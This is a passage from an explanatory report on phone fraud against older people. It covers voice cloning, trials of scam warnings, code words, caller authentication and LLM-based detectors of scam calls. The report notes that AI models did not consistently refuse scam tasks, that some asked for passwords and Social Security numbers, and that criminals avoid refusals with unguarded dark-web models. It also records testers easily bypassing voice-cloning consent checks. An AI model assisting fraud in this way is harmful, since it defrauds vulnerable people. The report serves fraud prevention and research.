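An AI caller that claims to be from the government uses the same story as the agent in Chicago, and the person who answers needs the same skills to recognize the scam. Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners often mistook AI readings of scam scripts for human ones, so the voice alone would probably not put many people on guard. But they did not measure whether people would obey the voice.

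AI could have its largest effect on the number of calls. Two-thirds of the people in Chicago were protected because the caller tried only twice and never spoke to them. Software can try 20 times for very little money, so being out would protect people less, though refusing to answer unknown numbers would still help. If loneliness does make people more likely to pay a scammer who offers company, AI would also make lonely people more profitable to target by lowering the cost of conversation.

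A scammer using a cloned voice avoids the questions that the sceptics in Chicago asked about who was calling and what they wanted. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, a 2026 study based on interviews in Hong Kong, describes older people using similar caution. One man kept asking a caller who addressed him as "uncle" for a name but never got one. Another interviewee advised hanging up on such calls, because "very few people ask you to guess who they are". A caller who sounds like a person's nephew does not need to ask them to guess. If the screen also shows the nephew's number, even someone who never answers calls from strangers is likely to pick up.

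For this reason, the Rush questionnaire may not predict well who would believe a cloned voice. Its statements are about telemarketers, unknown callers and offers that sound too good to be true, not a grandchild crying on the phone. Financial literacy should help little for the same reason. Cognitive decline should still matter, because checking the story while frightened means remembering where the grandchild is supposed to be, noticing what doesn't fit and thinking of someone else to ring.

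Close family ties could make older people more vulnerable to voice-cloning scams, but they could also protect them. The older people whom LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed relied on trusted relationships to detect scams, and scammers who clone a relative's voice exploit one of those relationships. People with no children or grandchildren are safe from most of these calls. But close relatives can also expose the fraud, as Sharon Brightwell's grandson did when he checked where his mother was.

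Voice cloning may change less than this suggests, because frightened relatives already believed impostors without it. But if cloning does deceive people who are ordinarily cautious, its victims should be more socially connected, more financially literate and more aware of scams than the victims of fake officials. Deborah Del Mastro, who was 64 and had her husband beside her, would fit that description, though one case isn't enough to test the prediction. Researchers could test it by giving the Rush questionnaire to victims of both kinds of call.

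## Do warnings, education and family code words work?

A warning can make people less likely to go along with a scam call, but in most trials the effect faded within weeks or months. Campaigns that reach thousands of people have had small effects or none. Agreeing on a family code word is the best-known advice about cloned voices, but no published trial seems to have tested it.

The Rush researchers believe that low scam awareness is partly an early sign of changes in the brain. If so, teaching people about scams may do little for those who need it most. To find out, researchers have to warn some people and not others, then compare how the two groups behave.

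### Warnings tested with a mock scam

Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes the trial that came closest to a real scam call. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) studied people who had already fallen for telemarketing fraud. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020), the researchers found participants through the US Postal Inspection Service and a commercial company, and did not ask for their consent. The participants therefore had no reason to expect a test.

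Older volunteers from an AARP call centre phoned some of the participants to warn them about either the scam the researchers planned to use later or a different one. A control group got no warning. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer rang with a mock scam, telling people they qualified for a federal grant and that his company would charge $279 to help them apply. He asked them to accept a package containing information and an invoice. The researchers sorted the answers into clear acceptance, sceptical acceptance, hesitant refusal and clear refusal.

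Both warnings reduced clear acceptances. People warned about the same scam more often gave a clear refusal, while people warned about a different one more often gave a sceptical acceptance, doubting the caller but taking the package anyway. After four weeks, the warning about the same scam no longer helped, but the warning about a different scam still did. People may remember the general idea of a warning for longer than its details, but the groups were small, so the difference could also be chance. Stanford's summary gives the direction of these effects without percentages, so it doesn't show how many frauds a warning call would prevent.

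*A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by the FTC-convened Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, describes two more such trials. In a 2003 AARP study, people who made up their own plan for getting off a telemarketing call responded less to a later mock pitch, but telling people to picture the caller as someone in a black ski mask at the door did not help. In a small 2016 study by Bullée and colleagues, participants who had received a leaflet about tech support scams two weeks earlier were no better at avoiding a staged one than people who had not seen it. They also had an ID holder with a warning on it, yet more than half complied with a request to enter a number from the back of that ID.

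In the Stanford trial, the caller offered money and did not frighten anyone. Fear could make a warning less useful, since research by Daiku and colleagues suggests that strong emotion makes it harder for people to recall and consider an earlier warning. The result is therefore better evidence about prize and grant scams than about a call from a sobbing grandchild.

### How quickly lessons fade

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger trial with 1,976 US adults, whose average age was 54. A third watched a three-minute video about investment fraudsters' techniques, such as promising huge returns or claiming that an offer is about to end. Another third read the same material, and the rest got no lesson. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent and genuine offers.

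Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got a reminder in the format they had not yet seen. The researchers retested 1,780 of the original participants after six months.

| When tested | Group | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers | Genuine minus fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight away | No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | −0.3 |
| Straight away | Text | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Straight away | Video | 3.2 | 4.8 | +1.6 |
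| After six months | No lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 | −1.0 |
| After six months | Lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

The lessons cut interest in fraudulent offers by about 40% at first. Six months later, people who had received a single lesson, whether text or video, were no different from the control group. People who had also received a reminder were still less interested, but the effect was about a quarter of its original size. Even this group preferred the fraudulent offers to the genuine ones.

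Burke and colleagues conclude that reminders make the effect last. Their design can't fully show this, because the people who got reminders had seen a lesson three months before the test, while the others had not seen one for six months. No group was tested three months after a single lesson, so the effect of any lesson may last three months and repetition may add nothing. Either way, a campaign that runs once a year would leave people unprotected for much of the time.

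The lessons also worked worst for people with low cognitive scores. Among the bottom third, the reminder had no detectable effect after six months. Those who had only read the text estimated the chance of losing money in a fraudulent offer at 5.9 percentage points lower than the control group did, so the lesson may have made them less cautious. This is a bad sign for older people with cognitive decline, although the trial compared people by test score, not age. It also measured what people said they would do with imaginary money, which is easier to change than what they do on the phone.

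The effects of other kinds of training fade too. The Advisory Group cites one security course whose benefits disappeared within a month and another that left people no better at spotting scam emails six months later. The benefits of practice may last longer than those of reading. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of fraud research, describes a 2025 trial in which people labelled emails and websites as real or fake and got immediate feedback. Written tips helped just as well at first, but only the people who had practised were still better after two to three weeks.

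### Campaigns sent to thousands of people

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) studied a mass warning that a large Danish bank sent to 11,447 clients over 40. The warning had no detectable effect on how many of them later became fraud victims. The bank did not choose the recipients at random, so the researchers compared how fraud changed over time among people who did and did not get the message. They also compared people just above a cut-off with people just below it. If the cut-off was the age limit, the result of that comparison applies more to 40-year-olds than to 80-year-olds.

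A modest benefit would be hard to detect. If 1% of the 11,447 clients became victims during the period studied, there would be about 114 victims. A warning that halved fraud would prevent 57 cases, which the researchers would probably notice. One that cut fraud by 10% would prevent 11, and the number of victims would vary by about that much through chance alone.

A 2025 trial by Langton and colleagues, also described by Hanoch and colleagues, reached people at much higher risk than the Danish bank's message, which went once to everyone over 40. The researchers posted a series of letters, brochures and flyers to households that postal inspectors had identified as victims of mail fraud. Over the next four months, these households were less likely to respond to another mail scam than households that had received nothing. The effect was small, but it could justify the cost of the post because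 repeat victims pay scammers so often.

Many warnings go unnoticed or are forgotten. In a survey that Hanoch and colleagues cite, more than a quarter of older adults could not recall getting any advice on fraud in the previous six months. They preferred to get such advice from friends and family.

### The cost of distrusting genuine calls

A trial that uses only mock scams cannot show whether a warning also makes people hang up on their doctor, pharmacy or bank. Burke and colleagues checked for this by including genuine offers. Immediately after the text lesson, interest in genuine offers fell by about 0.6 points, compared with 2.4 for fraudulent ones. After six months, the drop for genuine offers had disappeared.

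Other trials differ on whether lessons make people too suspicious. In a Kenyan experiment that Hanoch and colleagues describe, tips on spotting scam text messages helped people catch more scams but also led them to reject more genuine messages. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) found that anti-fraud lessons instead increased trust in the real payment provider among small businesses in Nigeria. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) warns that campaigns aimed at potential victims can increase fear of crime without reducing crime.

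Distrust can also make it harder to help people who are being scammed. FTC staff call older people who seem to be in the middle of a scam by someone posing as the FTC, but struggle to convince them the call is genuine. Someone who has learned to hang up on anyone claiming to be from the FTC would hang up on these staff too.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on both kinds of call:

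**net benefit = (scam calls × fall in chance of paying × average loss) − (genuine calls × rise in chance of refusing × cost of a refused call)**

Suppose an older woman gets 20 scam calls a year, and a warning halves her chance of paying on each one from 0.05% to 0.025%. If the average loss is $8,000, the warning saves her $40 a year. Suppose she also gets 40 genuine calls from unfamiliar numbers, and the warning raises her chance of refusing each one from 5% to 15%. She would refuse four more genuine calls a year, so the warning is worthwhile only if each refusal costs her less than $10. A call she can return in two minutes costs less than that, but a missed hospital appointment may cost far more. All these figures are invented. No trial of phone warnings seems to have measured how many more genuine calls people refuse and what those refusals cost them.

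A good trial would randomly assign older people to a warning or no warning, then ring each of them twice some weeks later, once with a mock scam and once with a genuine request from an organisation they use. The researchers would record who cooperated, hung up or rang back. Comparing the two groups' responses to each call would show whether the warning had improved people's judgment or only made them more suspicious.

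If about half of the people who answer cooperate without a warning, as in the Chicago experiment, such a trial would need about 385 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. The Chicago team spoke to only a third of its participants, and at that rate researchers would have to try to reach about 1,200 people per group.

### What the FTC's advisory group concluded

The Advisory Group found little research that directly tested scam warnings, so its committee also drew on studies of health campaigns and other public messages. Its recommendations are therefore partly informed guesses about what should work against fraud.

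One obstacle is that people think scams happen to others. In a survey of 2,000 adults, 83% said other people were more likely to be scammed than they were. Telling people they are at risk doesn't reliably change this, though vivid stories from victims might. The committee advises against showing victims as old and gullible, because people who don't see themselves that way may conclude they are safe.

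The committee recommends short messages with a few simple steps, repeated at intervals. A message should state the truth, for example that the government never asks for payment in gift cards, instead of repeating the scammer's claim. In one experiment, older adults who heard a false claim several times later remembered it as true. Older people also tend to remember positive messages better than negative ones, so the committee suggests stressing the benefits of acting, such as helping others avoid scams. It found no study that settles whether warnings about particular scams work better than warnings about scammers' general tactics.

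Warnings at the moment of decision often fail. In one study, a friendly researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill in a questionnaire. Those whose copy warned them on every page never to share personal data or bank details were not significantly less likely to give their bank account number. If people ignore a warning for a friendly stranger, they would probably ignore one for a grandchild's voice. Automatic warnings during a call and questions from bank staff face the same difficulty.

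### Code words, call-backs and second opinions

People worried about cloned voices are usually told to agree on a family code word, hang up and ring back on a known number, and talk to someone before paying. None of these steps requires them to judge whether a voice is real, which most people do badly. But no published trial seems to have tested any of them against a cloned voice, and the Advisory Group lists as an open question whether people follow step-by-step scam advice at all.

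A code word interrupts the scam near the start, when the caller claims to be a relative. Asking for it doesn't break a promise of secrecy, so a grandmother can do it even if the caller has begged her not to tell his parents. But she has to remember in a panic that there is a word, ask for it, and then refuse someone who sobs that he has hit his head and can't think. The protection shrinks quickly because each step can fail. To use invented percentages, if half of families agree on a word, 60% of the grandparents in those families remember to ask for it, and 70% of those hold firm against an excuse, the word would stop 21% of these calls (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7).

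Someone with memory loss may forget a family code word or give it away, just as some grandparents already give scammers their grandchild's name. A real grandchild in trouble may forget it too, so a wrong answer is a reason to call the grandchild back, not proof of fraud. A code word also does nothing against scammers posing as banks or officials, who accounted for about 97% of the impersonation reports to AARP's helpline in 2025.

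Ringing back works against more scams because it ends the call. Even if the scammer has spoofed the daughter's number, a call to her saved number still goes to her phone. A genuine caller loses only a few minutes. The number has to come from somewhere the caller doesn't control, such as an address book or the back of a bank card, because a number in a letter or a pop-up may connect to the scammer.

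Scammers also tell stories that discourage people from ringing back. Sharon Brightwell's caller said that the authorities had taken the phone. Deborah Del Mastro believed that kidnappers were holding her daughter, and a mother who believes that is unlikely to hang up. Someone else in the house could ring the daughter from another phone. If she doesn't answer, that may seem to confirm the story, so a written list of several relatives' numbers is better than a single number. A list also helps a person with a poor memory, but only if they think to use it.

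The best evidence for hanging up is the AARP trial in which people made their own plans for ending a call. In a field test by Kieffer and Mottola (2017), people who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of waiting and checking were much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer later. The Advisory Group notes that it is unclear whether the advice to wait contributed to this effect. Neither result shows that frightened people will call back.

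Talking to someone before handing over money is meant to break the victim's isolation, and a "gag order" forbids it. Older people who lost money to fake FTC staff told the FTC that threats of legal action had made them act before they could consult family or friends. The other person also needs to be outside the crisis. Del Mastro's husband was with her, but he believed the story too.

Advice can also come too late. Hanoch and colleagues describe an 82-year-old man who sent more than $900,000 in ten weeks to a woman he had met online and planned to marry. His children took him to see his bank's president and an FBI agent, but he believed neither and then set off to drive 1,000 miles to meet her.

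The evidence on talking to others is mixed. The Advisory Group cites research suggesting that having someone to talk to helps, but asking for advice about money made no difference in the survey of mail fraud victims. Lichtenberg and Hall (2025) piloted a three-session course that asks older people to choose a trusted advocate in advance. Risk factors for fraud fell among the first 50 participants, but that result doesn't show whether they would consult the advocate during a scam call.

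Each of these steps depends on remembering what to do, which can be hard for people with dementia. Hanoch and colleagues recommend that people choose someone, while they are still well, to oversee their finances and give that person legal authority through a trust or a power of attorney. The chosen person can then notice an unusual payment even if the older person has forgotten the call.

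## Can phone networks, handsets and AI companies stop the calls?

Technical barriers don't depend on a frightened person remembering what to do. AI companies can refuse to generate a scammer's fake voice or script, phone companies can check the caller's number and block the call, and software on the phone can monitor the conversation and warn the person. Most published tests of these barriers took place in laboratories or come from companies that sell them, and hardly any included older people.

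### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

A consent check should stop people from cloning a voice without the speaker's permission. In a strong version, the service displays a sentence for the speaker to read aloud and compares the recording with the uploaded sample. A scammer who has found a clip of someone's grandson on social media has no recording of him reading that sentence.

Many services ask for much less. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced a review of six cheap or free services. The organisation's researchers easily cloned a colleague's voice from public recordings on four of the six, according to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right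 to clone the voice.

Descript and Resemble AI required a spoken phrase before cloning a voice. NBC Miami reported that the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check and that only Descript's was somewhat effective. Descript was also one of four services that opened an account for anyone who gave a name or an email address, so police who traced a clone to the company might still not find the customer. Consumer Reports recommends collecting payment card details for this reason.

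Some companies reserve their strictest checks for their best voice clones. ElevenLabs told Proof News for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* that the professional version of its service verified the speaker's voice, but the reporters had tested a cheaper version. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech system that requires a live reading and a voice match for professional clones. For instant clones, the paper says, "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". This approach makes sense for protecting an actor whose voice a rival might want for an audiobook, but it does less to protect a grandparent from a scam call, where a few seconds of fairly convincing speech may be enough.

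Checks on famous voices have the same limitation. ElevenLabs has a list of "no-go voices", public figures whom users may not clone, but the list does not cover private individuals, such as a victim's grandson.

In July 2026 consumer advocates and law students tested Speechify, which by then asked users to read out a script. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to state attorneys general and the FTC, alleges that this check is ineffective and that the service does not filter out scam scripts. The testers say it voiced every scam script they tried, including a family emergency call. The complaint is written to persuade regulators and covers only one company.

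Voice-cloning companies could settle much of this by publishing their own figures. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how they check consent. She also asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at unauthorised cloning it had detected, how many of those it had caught before the clone was made, and how many users it had banned for scams. No replies seem to be public. Without such counts, outsiders can test the checks but can't tell how many criminals they stop.

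Even if one company's checks were perfect, criminals could switch to a less careful service or run cloning software on their own computers, where no company can ask for consent.

### Refusals by language models

Developers train commercial LLMs to refuse to help with fraud. A refusal could stop a criminal from drafting a script, and a model running an AI caller could refuse during a call.

AI models did not consistently refuse to help with scams in the experiments on AI callers and scam emails. OpenAI models asked for passwords and Social Security numbers, and some chatbots refused far less often than others. Newer models may refuse more often, so these results may not apply to the models on sale now.

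It is difficult for an AI model to refuse to help scammers because much of a scam call is ordinary language. Banks do write "We have noticed unusual activity on your account", and a request to translate that sentence doesn't show who will use it. A request for a whole script, in which a grandchild begs for bail money and secrecy, is easier to recognise as a possible scam, but novelists, fraud trainers and researchers who run mock scams ask for such scripts too.

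Consumer Reports wants voice-cloning companies to add a similar filter to block audio containing phrases common in scams. It would check the words just before a synthetic voice speaks them, whoever wrote them. It would have to let through fraud-awareness recordings that use the same phrases.

Criminals can avoid refusals by using models without safeguards, which developers sell on the dark web. Refusals therefore probably work best against people with little money or skill. Large call centres can keep using scripts that already work, even if a model refuses to write new ones.

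### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a pattern that a speech generator adds to its output. Listeners don't notice it, but software programmed with the pattern can find it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists watermarking among the safeguards that developers are still exploring, and the developers of *Alania-2* say they do not yet use it.

To protect someone during a call, a watermark would have to survive compression and the loss of high frequencies on the phone line. The phone or the network would also need to recognise the marks of many companies. A call without a watermark could come from a person or from a generator that adds no mark.

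Watermarks could be more useful after the crime. Sharon Brightwell's family had no way to show whether the voice she heard was a clone. A watermark in a recording of the call would have confirmed that it was and identified the company that made the voice, and that company could then have looked up the customer. But victims rarely record calls. Brookman also recommends that companies offer a tool for checking whether a recording came from their own product.

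### Caller authentication

Once a call enters the phone network, the first barrier is caller authentication, a system by which phone companies vouch for the number shown on the incoming call. The US version is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards.

The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, a code that other companies can verify but can't forge. The signature covers the number shown, the number called and the time. The company that delivers the call checks the signature to see which company vouched for the number and whether anyone changed it on the way. The signature also includes one of three attestation levels, based on how much the caller's company knows about the caller.

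| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer is entitled to use the number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether they are entitled to use the number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network, for example from a foreign carrier |

The system is aimed at spoofing. A criminal who displays a bank's real number, as users of Russian Coms did, should not get an A, because the number belongs to the bank. But a fake Medicare official calling from a legitimately rented number can get an A, because the attestation covers the caller's right to use the number, not what the caller intends to say.

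TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows that an A can mean little. The companies that signed the most robocalls gave most of them an A, 27% a C and very few a B. TransNexus sells products that block robocalls. Its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use those products, and they cover calls from 1,557 other companies, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026).

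These figures can be compared with ordinary traffic. The network technology company TNS found that 93% of signed calls between the largest US carriers had an A in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*. Suppose that 70% of signed robocalls and 93% of other signed calls have an A, that 27% and 7% have a C, and that one signed call in ten is a robocall (an invented share). Then:

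**chance that a call with an A is a robocall = (0.1 × 0.70) ÷ (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.93) ≈ 8%**

**chance that a call with a C is a robocall = (0.1 × 0.27) ÷ (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.07) = 30%**

An A barely changes the odds, but a C is a reasonable ground for suspicion. The calculation is rough because the two companies measured different calls, and many robocalls are a nuisance but not fraudulent. Calls from live scammers may also get a different mix of levels.

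Many calls arrive without a signature. TNS (2025) reported that 84% of calls between the largest carriers carried a verified signature in the first half of 2025. For calls between smaller carriers, the share was 17.5% over the whole year, according to BriefGlance. Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so a call can lose its signature when it passes through older equipment. Smaller carriers have been slower to replace that equipment, and TNS says criminals exploit the gap.

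The system also depends on the honesty of the companies that sign calls. Phone companies earn money from their customers' calls, so they have little reason to question a profitable customer. TNS (2026) lists "decreased trust in attestation" among its findings, and criminals have used SIM boxes to get attestations they should not have. In May 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, proposed tighter standards for signing and a way to cut off providers that enable illegal calls (FCC, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2026).

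Caller authentication could help most when a scammer clones a relative's voice and the call appears to come from that relative's number. WFLA reported that the number on Brightwell's phone looked like her daughter's. If the daughter's real calls always arrived with A-level attestation, a call from her number with C-level attestation or no signature would be suspicious, but Brightwell's phone or phone company would have had to act on the difference.

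### Labelling and blocking

Phone companies and call-screening apps also look at how a number behaves, so they can catch a criminal with an A. A number that makes thousands of short calls or attracts complaints gets a label such as "scam likely", or the network blocks its calls before the phone rings.

A blocklist can't catch a number that has no history. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* that criminals can change numbers often or display someone else's. Suppose a new number costs a criminal $5 and the network blocks it after 500 calls (both figures are invented). Changing numbers then adds one cent to the cost of each call. If the network blocked the number after ten calls, the change would add $0.50, as much as the voice for a ten-minute AI call at OpenAI's price. So how quickly a network blocks numbers matters at least as much as how many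 are on its blocklist.

Blocking reduces the number of scam calls that reach people, which AI callers would otherwise increase. Networks have a good chance of detecting software that repeatedly calls people from the same number. They are most likely to miss carefully targeted calls, such as a single call to a grandmother from a number that has never called anyone else. Too much blocking can also stop legitimate calls, because a hospital that calls hundreds of patients a day can look like a robocaller.

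### Software that follows the conversation

Once someone answers a scam call, only software that follows the conversation can still catch it. The software transcribes the call, and an LLM analyzes the transcript after each person speaks to determine whether to warn the user. Because this doesn't depend on the caller's number or on whether the voice is human, the same detector could catch a scam whether the user hears a trafficked worker, an AI caller or a clone of a grandson's voice.

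Shen and colleagues gave Chinese call transcripts to five LLMs, one speaker's turn at a time, and made the models choose between "fraud" and "safe". Some transcripts came from real calls posted on sites such as YouTube. The others were synthetic, and included honest calls written to include suspicious words such as "payment". The study did not test warnings on people, although the paper's title suggests it did.

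The models caught between 98% and 100% of the scams. On real calls, between 94% and 100% of their alerts were correct. On synthetic calls the figure fell to between 70% and 77% for four of the five models. That may not sound too bad, but about half of the test calls were scams, judging by the published scores. For a test of that kind:

**share of honest calls flagged = share of scams caught × (1 − share of alerts correct) ÷ share of alerts correct**

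For the model GLM-4, this gives 1.00 × 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%.

The researchers then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation. The table shows the results for the synthetic calls, with the flagged shares calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Scams caught, must decide | Honest calls flagged | Scams caught, may wait | Honest calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
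| GPT-4 | 100% | 30% | 98% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 32% | 98% | 29% |
| GLM-4 | 100% | 43% | 98% | 20% |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 100% | 43% | 94% | 17% |
| Doubao Pro | 98% | 6% | 90% | 0% |

All five models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But they will face the same difficulty, because honest calls also involve identity checks, money and urgent decisions. In one example, the detector raised the alarm when an airline agent helping a customer change a flight mentioned paying the fee. When given the option to wait, it correctly judged the call safe.

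Letting a detector wait before deciding can delay its warning. In a call from a fake police officer, the detector that had to decide raised the alarm at the sixth turn, while the one that could wait raised it at the tenth, when the caller asked for identity card details. A four-turn delay hardly matters in a scam like the one against Deborah Del Mastro, which lasted five and a half hours, but it matters more against an AI caller like the one in the role-play experiment, whose successful calls averaged 92 seconds.

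### Do warnings during a call make people more suspicious?

In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on people. The researchers, from Korea University, the Korean National Police Agency and Inje University, started with 571 recorded scam calls from 2015 to 2019 in which callers posed as prosecutors. The calls followed a very consistent order, so the team trained LLMs to predict the scammer's next line as well as to recognise the fraud.

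The researchers recruited 98 people aged 20 to 59 and included 90 in the main analysis, with 30 per group. Everyone heard the same simulated call through headphones and read the words on a tablet. The caller posed as a prosecutor's investigator and said criminals had opened bank accounts in the listener's name. The caller also set up a "recorded investigation", asked about bank balances and threatened a summons. One group got no warning. Another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. Throughout the call, the third group saw predictions of what the caller would say next, with the words "Warning!! This is a scam call", the police logo and an alert tone.

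After each stage, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the caller was to be a scammer.

| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Continuous predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduces the case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Says the listener is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Sets up the recorded investigation | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
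| 5. Threatens a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant only at stages 4 and 5. Kim and colleagues conclude that continuous predictions work better than a single warning, which they found no better than no warning (p = 0.34). But that comparison used suspicion ratings averaged over the whole call, and the single warning appeared only at stage 4, so the warning could not have affected the first three ratings.

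At stage 5, people who had seen one warning scored 1.2 points higher than people who had seen none, with a margin of error of about one point, calculated from the published averages and spreads. They scored only 0.1 points below the group that saw predictions throughout. These results suggest that a warning when the caller asks about money probably helps, but the experiment can't show whether continuous predictions add anything.

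The set-up favoured the warnings in other ways. The researchers showed only predictions they had judged accurate, but a real detector would sometimes be wrong. They told participants beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, so even people without a warning started out suspicious. Participants did not have to hang up or refuse to pay. No group heard an honest call, so the warnings may simply have made people distrust any caller, as some fraud lessons do.

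A real scammer could also persuade the victim to ignore the warning. Kim and colleagues expect a fake prosecutor to respond to an alert with legal threats or forged court documents. A grandmother might also dismiss the alert if a caller posing as her grandson has told her that the bank's systems wrongly flag bail payments.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Detectors look much better in a test where half of the calls are scams than they would on an ordinary phone, where scams are rare. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is a scam, and that a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. Out of 100,000 calls:

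**scams: 100, of which the detector flags 95**

**honest calls: 99,900, of which the detector flags 999**

**share of alerts that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%**

Fewer than one in ten of the detector's alerts are correct, although it is 99% accurate overall. Someone who gets five calls a day would see about 18 false alarms a year and fewer than two correct alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest call in 1,000.

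The published detectors are further from that target than their accuracy suggests. Kim and colleagues' best model, which would run on a police server, was right 98% of the time. False alarms made up 1% of its answers, but only half of the test calls were honest, so it flagged about 2% of the honest ones. A model small enough for a phone gave false alarms in 6% of its answers, which means it flagged about 12% of the honest calls.

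| Detector | Scams caught | Honest calls flagged | Alerts correct if 1 call in 1,000 is a scam | Alerts correct if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 49% |
| Kim and colleagues, server-sized model | 98% | 2% | 4.7% | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues, Doubao Pro, must decide | 98% | 6% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Kim and colleagues, phone-sized model | 98% | 12% | 0.8% | 8% |

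The lower three rows are probably too pessimistic about everyday calls, because the honest calls in those tests were police summonses or conversations full of suspicious words. A chat with a neighbour about the garden should set off far fewer alarms. On real calls, several of Shen and colleagues' models raised no false alarms. But when a test of *n* honest calls produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so it would take around 3,000 honest calls without a false alarm to show that a detector flags fewer than one in 1,000.

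Checking fewer honest calls would help as much as a better model. If nine in ten honest calls come from numbers in the person's address book, and the phone checks only calls from other numbers, about one checked call in 100 is a scam. In the worked example, half of the alerts would then be correct. But a scammer who displays a relative's number would escape the check, unless caller authentication exposed the false number first.

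Shen and colleagues warn that people who get too many false alarms may switch the software off. The wording of the alert matters too, because "this is a scam" is wrong and insulting when the caller is a real doctor. People could put up with many more mistakes from an alert that only suggests ringing back on a known number.

### Detectors of synthetic speech

Another kind of software analyzes the voice rather than the words. Developers train it on real and synthetic recordings to detect the faint traces that speech generators leave, then set a threshold above which it labels a voice synthetic. People are a poor substitute for such a detector, because they do barely better than guessing on some recent clones.

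These traces are unreliable. A detector learns the flaws of the generators in its training data, and a new generator may not share them. The cloning systems of 2018 and 2023 worked in quite different ways, so a detector trained only on the older one would have recognized few flaws in the newer one. A phone line also removes any trace in the high frequencies. Compression, background noise and a cheap microphone can hide other traces, and can make a real voice sound artificial.

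A company can therefore truthfully report high accuracy on clean recordings from voice generators in its detector's training data, even if the detector does much worse on real calls. A more useful test would use generators released after the detector was trained, play every clip over real phone lines, and report how often the detector flags older people's real voices as fake as well as how many clones it catches. Hiya and Pindrop both sell products in this field, so they have an interest in high scores.

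Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would probably miss most scam calls, because most scam callers still seem to be human. If Gallup's 12% figure for AI involvement held for phone scams, the detector would miss 88% of them. It would also flag legitimate automated calls from pharmacies and delivery firms.

A synthetic-voice alert would mean much more when the caller claims to be a relative. Few people call their family with a synthetic voice, so the alert would be strong evidence of fraud. Software that considered both the voice and the caller's claimed identity would raise fewer false alarms than software that considered only one.

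### Do these tools reach people over 80?

People over 80 report more losses to phone calls than to any other kind of contact, and older people are much more likely than younger ones to have a landline. Measures that stop scammers at the source, such as a voice-cloning company refusing to serve them, protect people whether or not they own a smartphone.

A phone company can block a call in its own network before it reaches a landline, but a label such as "scam likely" helps only if the phone has a display and its owner can read it. Old copper lines can't carry a call's signature to the handset, and customers of small carriers with older equipment are the least likely to get signed calls.

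Software that follows the conversation needs a fairly recent smartphone. Kim and colleagues designed their app for people on speakerphone, who can watch the screen during the call. An older person who holds the phone to their ear won't see the alert, and may miss the tone if their hearing is poor. The experiment's 90 participants were all 59 or younger, so it can't show whether older people would notice a warning, understand it and trust it over the caller.

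The same checks could run in the phone company's network and cover any phone, but then the company would have to listen to its customers' conversations. Kim and colleagues propose keeping the analysis on the handset, with the user's consent, partly to avoid this. Landline users can instead use a device or service that lets through only approved numbers, which requires no AI and no decision during the call. A scammer who spoofed an approved number would still get through, and a relative might have to add the hospital's number before the hospital could call.

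## What can banks, laws and police do?

Payment is the last point at which someone else can stop a deceived person from losing money. A bank or shop can delay the payment or ask about it, and lawmakers can give banks a reason to do so by making them share the loss. Police usually become involved after at least some of the money has gone.

### Holding and questioning payments

Holding a payment gives the victim time to find out that the scammer's story is false. A grandson who is supposedly in jail will probably answer his phone or turn up within a day or two. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to delay a payment by up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In the United States, FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, lets firms hold a withdrawal by a customer aged 65 or over for 15 business days, extendable to as many as 55, if they suspect financial exploitation.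 Several states give banks a similar power.

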